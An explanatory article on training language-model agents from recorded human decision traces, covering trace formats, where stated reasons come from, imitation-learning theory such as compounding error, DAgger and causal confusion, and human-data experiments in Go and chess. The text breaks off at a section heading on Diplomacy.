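# Learning Agent Behaviour from Human Decision Traces: When Recorded Human Process Data Helps or Harms a Language-Model Agent

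## What a human decision trace is and how an agent is given one

A human decision trace is a time-ordered record of what a person saw and did at each step of a task, with or without the person's reasons. Researchers and companies collect these records from online shoppers and from auditors and other workers, and use them to shape the behaviour of language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The idea is older than language models. Robot engineers have long recorded people guiding a mechanical arm so that the arm can repeat the movement, and the wider field of imitation learning studies how machines can learn tasks from examples of people doing them.

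Some people who use these records want an agent that acts as people do, for instance to test a shop's website on simulated customers. Others want an agent that does the job well, and hope a skilled person's record will teach it how. They often don't say which they want, even though the same record can help with one aim and harm the other. The record's effect also depends heavily on what it contains, who wrote the reasons in it, and how it is given to the model.

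### Agents, policies and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns its output into actions, such as clicking a button or querying a database, and feeds the results back to the model. *RefactorBench* (2025) defines a language agent as a core model that receives an instruction, acts through a set of tools and gets back partial observations. The observations are partial because a screen or a tool's reply shows only some of the environment's state.

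In the notation of *When to Intervene?* (2026), *g* is the goal, *o*₀ is what the agent sees at the start, *a*₁ is its first action, *o*₁ is what it sees next, and so on. Recorded reasoning, where there is any, is *r*₁, *r*₂, and so on. The trace so far is τ. The policy π is the rule, learned or not, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent draws its next action from π(*a* | *g*, τ), which gives a probability to each possible action *a*.

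A person's trace can have the same format as an agent's, which makes it easy to give to an agent. *OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of real Amazon shopping sessions, stores a timestamped list of actions, the web page in view at each action, and a list of reasons in which most entries are empty. The full dataset has 28,904 actions and 604 reasons, because the browser plug-in that logged the sessions prompted shoppers for a reason only occasionally.

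In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop to refund £42 for a cracked kettle, and a clerk handles the request. A record of only the outcome would be the single line "Kettle, £42, refund approved." The table shows the same case step by step.

| Step | What the clerk saw | What the clerk did | The clerk's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message: the kettle arrived cracked | Opened the order | (none) |
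| 2 | Delivered 12 days ago; the shop takes returns for 30 | Opened the customer's photograph | "In time. Let's see the damage." |
| 3 | A crack through the base, but a sound box | Opened the courier's notes | "Odd that the box is fine. Did someone drop it?" |
| 4 | A note that the parcel fell at the depot | Opened the refund form | "Courier's fault, then. Under fifty pounds I don't bother with the refund history." |
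| 5 | A form offering refund, replacement or refusal | Approved the refund and asked for no return | "Not worth the postage." |

The table is a reasoned trace, a decision trace in which some or all steps carry a stated reason. Removing the last column would make it an action-only trace, which records situations and actions but no reasons. Both versions end with the outcome, the approved refund.

A reader can learn much more from the action-only trace than from the outcome. It lists the evidence the clerk looked at, in order, so a reader who knows the shop's rules will notice that the clerk never opened the customer's refund history, which (let us say) the rules require. But it doesn't show why the clerk approved the request. The courier's note, the photograph or the low price could each explain the decision, and each would imply a different response if the next request were for a £300 coffee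 machine that also fell at the depot. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *Trace2Policy* system turns expert auditors' records into rules, similarly complain that business event logs let an analyst discover what staff did, but not why. The reason at step 4 rules out many of the possible explanations, but no column records what a colleague told the clerk over lunch about a bad batch of kettles. Hidden information of this kind causes a separate problem in the theory of imitation.

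### Where the reasons come from

The words in the last column could have been produced in four ways, some of which give better evidence of the clerk's actual reasons than others.

The clerk may have spoken them while working. A think-aloud report is what a person says while deciding, as opposed to an explanation given afterwards. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, call this concurrent verbalisation, meaning that the person voices information while attending to it. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, want participants to focus on the task and voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them to anyone. They recommend warming up on a multiplication such as 24 × 36, which produces scraps like "carry the 2". Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, told people playing an arithmetic game to try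 to say everything that went through their minds, and used a voice detector to prompt anyone who went quiet. A real think-aloud report from the clerk would be less tidy than the table ("twelve days, fine... crack, yes... box is all right though"). Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, contrasts the prompt "keep talking", which probably doesn't change the train of thought, with "Tell me why you did this", which gives the person the new task of explaining.

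The clerk may instead have recalled the reasons afterwards, in which case both the delay and the question affect the answer. A clerk asked a minute later what went through their mind at step 4 can try to remember, but one asked on Friday how they decide refunds in general has to piece together an account from whichever cases come to mind. The pop-ups that Wang and colleagues used had an 8 per cent chance of appearing soon after an action, but they still asked the shopper to explain it. Any such reason may be a rationalisation, which is a reason produced after the action to fit it and need not be what caused it. Experiments have to measure how often people's accounts of themselves go wrong in this way.

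An interviewer can also draw the reasons out. A common technique is the Critical Decision Method, which *Designing for implementation*, a study of screening for partner violence in Canadian trauma care, describes as a semi-structured, retrospective interview about decisions in high-stakes situations. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, set out its four passes:

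1. The expert picks an incident and tells it from beginning to end.
2. Interviewer and expert settle the timeline and mark the points of decision.
3. The interviewer goes back into those points for detail, including gut feelings.
4. The interviewer asks what the expert would have done had things been different, for instance if the patient had caught another pathogen.

For the clerk, that last question might be "What if the courier's note had been blank?" The answer concerns a case that never happened, so no recording of the clerk's screen could contain it. But the interview still relies on memory, and the interviewer's questions influence which reasons come up. Some interviewers separate the two kinds of content from the start. The guide in *Fault tree analysis-adapted knowledge structuring* has one module for steps, branches and exceptions and another for the purposes and decision rules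 behind them.

Finally, a model may have written the reasons. To produce a synthesised reason, a model is shown the situation and the action a person took, and asked for a thought that leads from one to the other. *SideQuest* (2026) prints a prompt of this type, although the answer to be justified there is not a person's. The model receives the history and the correct solution, and must write what an agent would think "in the moment" without mentioning that it has the solution. A synthesised reason can read just like a think-aloud report, but it is a rationalisation by a model that took no part in the decision. For the kettle, a model would probably write that the courier's note settled who was to blame. It would have little reason to write that the clerk doesn't check the refund history below fifty pounds, which is the most informative thing in the table.

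Many "human" traces mix human and machine-generated data. In Zha and colleagues' pipeline, software logs the windows, clicks and keystrokes of two expert auditors, and a vision-language model then turns the logs into decision records and writes the reasoning in them. It is also not always obvious who performed the actions. Wang and colleagues point out that several well-known web datasets contain synthetic clicks or clicks by annotators, where a reader might expect those of users doing their own tasks.

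### Routes from the record to the agent

The most direct way to give an agent a trace is to paste it into the prompt as an example, called an in-context demonstration. This changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so the effect lasts only while the example stays in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) uses demonstrations that come from a computed optimal policy, not from people. A program writes the example trajectories out as text and puts them alongside the history of the current case, and the model generates the next action.

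A shop with ten thousand past cases cannot fit them all in the prompt, so it may retrieve the few that most resemble the new request. Typically a small model converts each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar texts get similar lists, and a search finds the nearest ones. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), whose stored cases come from a stronger model, indexes the goal, the plan and the reasoning at each step separately. An action-only trace has no reasoning to index, so the search has to rely on what the clerk saw and did, and two requests can look alike on the screen even though they should be decided on different grounds.

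Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning on traces is usually behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. At every recorded step, training raises the probability π(*a* | *g*, τ) of the action the clerk took. If the trace contains reasons, the model can also learn to write a reason before it acts, in which case it imitates the wording of the reasons as well as the actions.

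Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts instead of on recorded answers. To reward the model for matching the person, a trainer shows it the situation at step 4, lets it reason freely, and gives it 1 if it opens the refund form, as the clerk did, and 0 otherwise. Only the action is scored, so the model may match the clerk for reasons the clerk never had. A reward for something else, such as a refund that holds up at audit, would not depend on what the clerk did.

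The remaining route is to distil the traces into written rules. A person or a model reads many traces and drafts rules such as "if the courier admits damage and the price is under £50, approve without a return". Zha and colleagues then test the draft on cases with known answers and sort the errors by cause: no rule covers the case, a rule gives the wrong action, or two rules conflict. They revise the rules and keep a change only if it doesn't break cases that were already correct. The finished rules can go into a prompt, or a programmer can turn them into ordinary code. Staff can also read the rules and object to them, which is hard to do with model weights.

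### Acting like the clerk and getting refunds right

Fidelity is how closely an agent's actions match those of the people it is meant to imitate, either action by action or in their overall distribution. Task success is whether the agent reaches the goal, regardless of how a person would have done it. The two mostly go together when the clerk is careful and consistent, but this clerk habitually skips the refund history on cheap items.

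Suppose the clerk approves a hundred refund requests under £50 that all look plausible, but three are from customers who claim a refund on nearly everything they buy. An agent that has learned the clerk's habit also approves all hundred, so it has perfect fidelity and gets three cases wrong. Another agent checks the customer's history every time and refuses those three. It gets all hundred right but agrees with the clerk on only 97 decisions, and its step-by-step agreement is even lower because the clerk never opened the history. A manager forecasting what the present staff will pay out next month should prefer the first agent, but the second is plainly better for deciding the refunds.

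A similar conflict arises in shopping. Wang and colleagues observe that developers mostly train web agents to complete tasks in the fewest, most direct steps, while real users meander. An agent that buys a kettle in four clicks completes its task but poorly imitates a shopper who reads reviews for twenty minutes and leaves without buying.

Fidelity can mean matching the clerk's decision in each case or matching how often the clerk makes each decision. If the photograph is blurred, suppose the clerk approves 70 per cent of the time and asks for a better picture 30 per cent of the time, with no pattern that anyone can find. An agent that always approves will match the clerk in 70 per cent of cases, the best rate available, but it misrepresents the clerk's overall behaviour because it never asks for a better picture. An agent that approves at random 70 per cent of the time reproduces the distribution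 exactly, but matches the clerk's decision in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### What may carry over

Transfer is whether what the agent learned from traces holds for people, tasks, settings or models not in the record. An agent that learned from one clerk might have to predict another who always checks the history (a new person), handle warranty claims (a new task), or handle refunds at a shop with different software and a 14-day limit (a new setting). Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a rule about the courier's liability could still apply at a shop with different software but be useless for warranty claims.

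Many failures of transfer come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training record and those the agent faces when it acts. Outside events can cause it, as when returns surge after Christmas. The agent can also cause it by making a mistake that leads to a screen the clerk never had to deal with, where one error can easily lead to another.

The fourth kind of transfer, to a new model, depends heavily on the route. Fine-tuned weights belong to the model that was trained, so a team that switches to another model has to train again from the traces. A demonstration or a rule document is text that any model can read. Zha and colleagues keep their rules outside any particular model partly for this reason. However, a document that one model needs may add nothing to what another already knows, or may lead it to override a judgement that was already better than the clerk's.

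## What the theory of imitation predicts

Behavioural cloning treats each step of a trace as a separate training example, but when the trained agent acts, each action affects which situation it faces next. Much of the theory of imitation is about the consequences of this difference. Researchers developed the theory for cars, robots and video games, often with a computer program as the demonstrator, but it makes fairly definite predictions about when a human trace should help an agent.

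### How small errors accumulate

An early driving network had this problem. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) trained a small neural network on simulated road images to steer a van. Three years later, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described training it on a human driver instead. The network received a 30-by-32-pixel image of the road and learned to match the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of training at roughly 4 miles per hour, it could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

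A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the record contains no examples of steering a van back after it has drifted towards the verge, which the network will do sooner or later. Pomerleau dealt with this by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the recorded steering to match. In fourteen of every fifteen new training examples, therefore, both the image and the steering were computed rather than recorded. This works because the correction can be calculated from the van's distance from the centre. A refund clerk's screen offers no comparable way to calculate how to recover from a mistake.

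A short calculation shows how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, the agent can lose at most 1 at each step, and the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. The agent stays on the demonstrator's path until its first mistake, so its error rate up to then is ε. After that, it may face situations that the record doesn't cover, where nothing in its training limits how badly it does, and in the worst case it loses the maximum at every remaining step. The first mistake could come at any of the *T* steps, with probability at most ε at each, and leads to a loss of at most *T*. The expected loss compared with the demonstrator is therefore at most *T* × ε × *T*, or *T*²ε.

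With 20 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the quadratic bound is 20² × 0.01 = 4 lost steps. If each slip affected only its own step, the loss would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The upper bound of 4 is loose because a late slip has few steps left to spoil. An agent that loses every step from its first slip onwards loses 2.0 on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) repeats an example from earlier work in which the loss would be about 1.9. But doubling the task to 40 steps raises that agent's average loss from 2.0 to 7.2, while the loss when slips affect only their own step rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

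Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent first trains on the expert's own runs. Then it acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This gives the agent examples of what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

We can bound the resulting loss by comparing an agent that takes the first five steps before the expert takes over with one that takes the first six. The outcomes differ only if the agent errs at the sixth step, and then by at most *u*, the largest extra loss that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes every later step. Adding up these differences over all *T* steps gives a loss of at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the agent itself reaches. If *u* is 1, the 20-step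 task loses at most 0.2 steps instead of up to 4.

The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because it assumes that training can also reach 1 per cent error on the agent's own, messier situations. The value of *u* also depends on the task. It is small if the agent opens the wrong order and can undo that with one click. But if the agent permanently closes the customer's case, even the expert can't recover in the remaining steps, so *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes the bound *T*²ε again.

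Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator. An agent trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it had, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, it stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings had no examples of getting over an obstacle from right beside it.

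DAgger needs an expert who will keep answering questions about the agent's mistakes. A company that has only last year's recordings can't use it, so it matters how well an agent can learn from recordings alone.

### When copying alone may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can do considerably better than the worst case. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which language models already train on. For a recorded action *a* in situation *s* it is −log π(*a* | *s*), so the penalty is larger the less probable the policy made the action that the demonstrator took. They also counted mistakes by the run instead of by the step. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, an agent that makes no mistake along the demonstrator's path never leaves it, and what matters is the share of whole runs that contain any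 mistake. With *n* recorded runs, they proved, the loss is very likely (with probability at least 1 − δ) to be no more than

8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

where *R* is the range of the total score for a run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps doesn't appear. If each step is worth up to one point then *R* equals *T*, and the loss grows in proportion to *T*, where the standard analysis of cloning had *T*². The older bound still holds for a given per-step error. But its worst case needs errors that are spread thinly over many runs, so that each one ruins a different run, and training on the logarithmic loss limits how many runs contain an error at all.

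The result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, the total score has a limited range, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the policy shares its parameters across steps, as a language model does. Separate parameters for each step bring back the extra factor of *T*. If the demonstrator is not deterministic, the loss shrinks only with 1/√*n*, and in the worst case the number of runs an agent needs again grows with *T*², even if the agent can ask the demonstrator for corrections.

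Real clerks probably violate at least two of these conditions. A clerk who approves some refunds with blurred photographs but not others isn't deterministic. If a clerk acts on something the agent can't see, no rule based on the agent's screen can match the clerk's policy, so the candidate set can't include it. Foster and colleagues say that the effect of length is subtle in that case, and that for the simplest right-or-wrong loss the leftover error is again multiplied by the number of steps.

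Their experiments met the conditions by design, since the demonstrators were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture. Longer runs did no noticeable harm in a walking simulation and an Atari game. Longer sequences did do harm in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because they required a more complex expert. Since none of the demonstrations came from people, the experiments support the mathematics but don't show that human traces satisfy its assumptions.

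### More information, worse driving

Besides the random slips discussed so far, a cloned policy can make systematic errors by responding to something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees only the windscreen. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light is already on in most of the frames where the driver is braking, and the first network can predict the recordings very well by braking whenever the light is on. This fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car starts braking, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives well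 despite having less information, because without the light it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

The same thing happens without a contrived light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results from a realistic driving game, in which one agent received the car's recent path as well as the current view. It predicted held-out recorded actions better than an agent without that history (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. They also produced the effect in the game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. After training on computer-generated demonstrations, the agent shown the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in the game than the agent without it.

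Language-model agents can have this problem because their prompts usually contain their own earlier actions. Suppose the shop's software shows a "refund in progress" banner from the moment the clerk opens the refund form. An agent could predict most of the clerk's later steps from the banner alone without learning when to open the form. A high score on held-out steps of a trace is therefore weak evidence that the agent will work.

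To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ask the expert about the situations where these versions disagree most, or let the versions act and compare their scores. Both methods need information from outside the recordings to determine which cue the demonstrator was using.

### Facts that are missing from the record

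In the braking example, the pedestrian is visible but the network relies on the dashboard instead, so masking the dashboard fixes the problem. Masking can't help if the fact behind the decision was never on the screen.

Suppose that one morning in five, the courier's depot calls the clerk to say that a shelf has collapsed on that week's kettles. The clerk then approves every kettle refund that day without opening the photograph, but always opens it on other days. Nobody records the calls. An agent that learns from the traces and uses only the current case will skip the photograph a fifth of the time, at random, whether or not the depot has called. It will match the clerk's average, but it will still open most of the photographs after a call and will skip some that the clerk would have opened on other days.

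Trying to fix this by giving the agent the day's earlier cases can make things worse. In the records, a skipped photograph is strong evidence that the depot called. If the agent happens to skip the first photograph of the day, its history resembles that of a day with a call, so it keeps skipping photographs.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model that learns from the expert's choices will correctly predict a prize every time the expert opens a box. When the model imitates the expert without access to what the expert knows, it picks a box at random but still predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is a half.

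The error is a single term in Bayes' rule. Write θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for what the agent sees afterwards. When the expert acted, the probability of θ should be proportional to

p(θ) × p(*a* | θ) × p(*o* | θ, *a*)

When the agent chose *a* itself, without knowing θ, the middle term must be dropped because the choice carries no information about θ, although the outcome still does.

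Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot-machine arms. The good arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A simulated expert pulls the good arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitator tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the good one should fall from 20 per cent to about 8. With the middle term left in, it rises to 33 per cent, because the expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is good, and that outweighs the failure to win. Each further failure doubles the odds of arm 3 relative to any untried arm. In one run they show, the imitator pulled arm 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds, although arm 1 was the good one. With the term removed, the imitator tried several arms in each of three runs and settled mostly on arm 1.

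A language model reads its own earlier output and the user's words as one stream of text, so Ortega and colleagues expect it to show the same confusion. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. They add that the problem is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough to outweigh the mistaken inference. Otherwise, a larger archive won't help. They describe a remedy in which the expert says what they would have done at each point the agent reached, much as in DAgger.

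Other researchers are more hopeful about history. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proved that an agent can eventually do as well as an expert with hidden knowledge if the hidden fact stays fixed through the episode, leaves traces in what the agent sees, and doesn't make early mistakes irreversible. The depot accident meets all three conditions. An agent that opens the first few photographs of the day will see crushed kettles, and then it can reasonably stop looking. But their proof covers only agents that train on their own runs. In a simulated running task with trained policies as demonstrators, cloned agents did worse with a short history than without one, while DAgger agents showed no sharp decline.

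Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, removed the need to question the expert. Their motivating case is a driver who has heard a forecast of ice and slows down on a road that looks clear. An imitator without the forecast may take its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. Their method lets the agent explore to learn how the world behaves under each hidden condition, then uses that knowledge to infer which condition applied in each recorded run. This works only if the hidden condition affects what the agent later observes. If the clerk's phone call had been from a manager asking for leniency towards a friend, no later screen would reflect it, and the agent could not infer it from history or exploration.

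### Demonstrators with different habits

Most collections of traces come from several people, and who made each decision is often another hidden fact. Suppose one clerk always checks the refund history and lets customers keep the broken item, while a second never checks the history but always requires the item back. Each has some protection against fraud. An agent that learns equally from both, and chooses each step independently of the last, will skip the history half the time and waive the return half the time. In a quarter of cases it will do both, which neither clerk does, and have neither clerk's protection.

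Unlike on the day of the depot call, the agent can treat its own past actions as evidence here. If it has checked the history, continuing like the first clerk keeps its behaviour consistent and creates no false beliefs about the world, because the clerks have different habits but face the same facts. An agent that can see its earlier steps can therefore reproduce both clerks in the right proportions. This is useful for forecasting what the whole department will do, but for deciding refunds it may be better to imitate the clerk with the better results.

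Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured the harm from pooling demonstrations by people who remotely steered simulated robot arms. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of varying skill gave 300 between them. On the task of putting a square nut on a rod, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time with the single operator's demonstrations and 52.7 per cent with the six operators' demonstrations. The success rate of a version with a memory of recent steps fell much less, from 84.0 to 78.0 per cent.

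That comparison mixes differences in skill with differences in style. Mandlekar and colleagues also divided the six operators by skill, which partly separates the two. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two worst operators to 100 from the two best lowered the success rate of plain cloning on the same task from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. The weak demonstrations evidently contained something useful that the version with memory could use, perhaps because recent steps show which sort of operator is acting.

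### What a reason could add

Ortega and colleagues sum up their argument by saying that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". By reasons they mean the facts that the expert acted on, such as where the prize is. A stated reason is only a report, and it may or may not contain those facts. Its possible value is easier to see with the reason as an intermediate variable *z* between the situation *s* and the action *a*:

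p(*a* | *s*) = Σ p(*z* | *s*) p(*a* | *s*, *z*), summed over every possible *z*

The first factor is the chance that the person has a given reason in this situation, and the second is the chance of the action given that reason. Suppose that in 80 per cent of cases the clerk reading the courier's notes thinks "courier's fault, and cheap", and then opens the refund form 95 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, the clerk isn't sure who is to blame and opens the form 30 per cent of the time. The overall chance that the clerk opens the form is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82.

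An agent trained on actions alone can learn the 0.82 directly if it has enough examples of this exact situation, and the reasons then add nothing. Reasons matter when examples are few or the situation is new. For the £300 coffee machine, the word "cheap" suggests that 0.82 may no longer apply. A reason can also show that the driver braked for the pedestrian, which rules out the brake light as the cause, or that the depot rang.

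The best demonstration of the benefit uses reasons that no person gave. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, took demonstrations from algorithms and recorded the intermediate computations as well as the final actions. In a maze, the demonstrator was a search program that spreads outwards from the agent's position until it hits the goal, then traces the route back. Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the search at each stage. If the snapshots are *x*₀ to *x*_L, their method, procedure cloning, learns

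p(*a*, *x* | *s*) = p(*x*₀ | *s*) × p(*x*₁ | *x*₀, *s*) × … × p(*a* | *x*₀, …, *x*_L, *s*)

The network predicts the first snapshot from the maze, each later snapshot from the earlier ones, and finally the action. At test time it gets only the maze and must generate the snapshots itself. In the larger of two maze sizes, ordinary cloning solved nearly all the mazes it had trained on and none of the new ones, while procedure cloning generalised to new mazes.

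Yang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the search as a side task while predicting the action directly from the maze. This is like asking someone to decide and, separately, to write an explanation. It helped only in the small maze, not the large one. Procedure cloning's gain seems to depend on computing the action from the intermediate steps. On a robot task of sweeping particles into bowls, procedure cloning reached 83.9 per cent success, against 78.2 for the best earlier method. The intermediate step in that task was just the coordinates of the point the scripted demonstrator was heading for.

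In all these cases the recorded procedure produced the action, because it was the program's own working, whereas a person's stated reason may not have produced what they did. Yang and colleagues suggest that one could ask a human demonstrator to explain their thinking, but they didn't test this. *Thought Cloning* (2023) proposes training agents on what people say while acting, but its experiments used synthetic thoughts.

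A wrong *z* can do harm, because an agent that has learned to rely on its reasons will follow a bad one. Suppose an agent without reasons picks the right action 85 per cent of the time. With reasons, it is right 95 per cent of the time after a correct reason and 30 per cent after a wrong one. It then has to produce the correct reason in about 85 per cent of cases to match the agent without reasons, and below that rate the reasons make it less accurate.

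This problem is particularly awkward when a recorded reason cites a fact the agent can't see. If the clerk's reason is "the depot rang about these", the agent can learn to write that sentence on days when nobody rang. It then acts on its own invention, which is a verbal form of the delusion Ortega and colleagues describe. It is safer to treat such a reason as a sign that the calls matter and start giving the agent a log of them.

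Some reasons are useless without being harmful. A reason that restates the action ("I should open the refund form now") makes the last factor easy to learn, but predicting the reason is then as hard as predicting the action was. Synthesised reasons are at particular risk of this, because the model that writes them has already been given the action. So are reasons from any method that scores them by how well they predict the action. A rationalisation unrelated to the decision may also be harmless, if the agent learns to ignore it. It becomes dangerous when it happens to correlate with the action in the record but not elsewhere, as the brake light did.

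### Predictions that experiments can test

A language model comes to a trace already knowing a great deal, including how to recover from many ordinary mistakes, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over from small networks and slot machines. An example in the prompt doesn't retrain the model at all, and the bounds for cloning don't directly cover it. The theory still suggests what to look for:

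1. Agreement with a recording, step by step, should overstate how well an agent does when it acts for itself. The gap should widen with the length of the task and with how hard mistakes are to undo, and corrections of the agent's own mistakes should then be worth more than the same number of new recordings.
2. A longer history may improve an agent's predictions of the next recorded action and make its live performance worse.
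3. Where people acted on facts that the agent can't see or infer, more recordings won't close the gap. Supplying the facts should.
4. For task success, a small set of traces from one good worker can beat a larger mixed set. For fidelity to a whole workforce the mixed set should be better, as long as the agent can keep to one person's habits within a case.
5. Reasons should help most when traces are few, when the case is unfamiliar, or when several explanations fit the same action. With plenty of data on familiar cases they should add little.
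6. If an agent benefits from the content of the reasons, swapping them for plausible reasons that didn't lead to the action should remove the benefit or reverse it. If the benefit survives the swap, it came from something else, such as the extra text giving the model more room to compute.

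## Experiments with human game records and demonstrated tasks before language-model agents

Games offer millions of recorded human decisions, an agreed score, and a simulator in which an agent can try its own moves any number of times. Refund departments rarely have these. Researchers could therefore train one agent with human records and another without them, then compare the two on fidelity and task success. Several groups did so between 2017 and 2023, first with board games and later with Minecraft and a simulated maze. Others compared good and bad human demonstrators of robot tasks. Nearly all the human records were action-only traces.

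### Go: better prediction and weaker play

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. The network then trains to match the search's choices and the game's final result, and the cycle repeats.

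In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a self-taught network with one of the same architecture trained to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games, to find out what human games would have contributed. In games between professionals, the human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught network was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3 per cent of professional moves.

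Agreement of 49.0 per cent is surprisingly high for a network that had never seen a human game. A good move is often good whoever plays it, so a capable agent will agree with skilled people about half the time without imitating them. Human records raised agreement by only about five percentage points. A raw agreement score can therefore suggest that an agent imitates people much more closely than it does, unless it is compared with the score of an agent trained without human data.

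Through self-play, the program also found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later found variations they didn't know. The version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and architecture but was also trained on human games and used hand-designed features. The match therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it provides no evidence that they improved final playing strength.

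Go is unusually easy to learn without human data because its rules are exact and every game has a winner. In self-play, the opponent is also always about as good as the learner, so even random play produces some wins to learn from.

### Chess: predicting players of a given strength

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the moves that chess players of a given strength would make, including bad ones. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from the 1100s to the 1900s. The test set for each band had about 500,000 positions and left out the openings and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

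The usual way to make a chess engine play like a weaker person is to limit how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, which matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. They also tested Leela, an engine that learns by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, at various stages of its training. Leela matched at most 46 per cent of human moves, and one version matched about 40 per cent whether the player's rating was 1100, 1500 or 1900.

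The Maia networks correctly predicted between 46 and 52.9 per cent of human moves, and each did best on players close to the rating band it had trained on. They were also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. Weak players evidently have habits that a handicapped expert doesn't reproduce. A company will probably have the same problem if it tries to simulate shoppers by making an efficient shopping agent worse.

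Maia predicted single moves well but didn't match the playing strength of the people it imitated. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia seems to play better than those people when it always plays its most probable move, because averaging over many players removes each one's odd mistakes. The strongest Maia seems to play worse than the people it imitates, except in very fast games, where players have little time to plan.

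McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues raised accuracy by keeping the search closer to Maia's own move probabilities. With the right setting, it rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated in the 1900s. For players rated in the 1100s, it rose only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent, and a looser setting lowered it to 47.4 per cent. This fits the idea that strong players look further ahead, so a model that also looks ahead copies part of how they decide. At some settings, search improved both fidelity and task success. The model predicted people better than the same network without search and won more than 90 per cent of games against it.

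*Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's separate networks with one model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) uses Maia as its baseline and reports a 25 per cent improvement from a method that also models how players think.

### Diplomacy: when other people are part of the task

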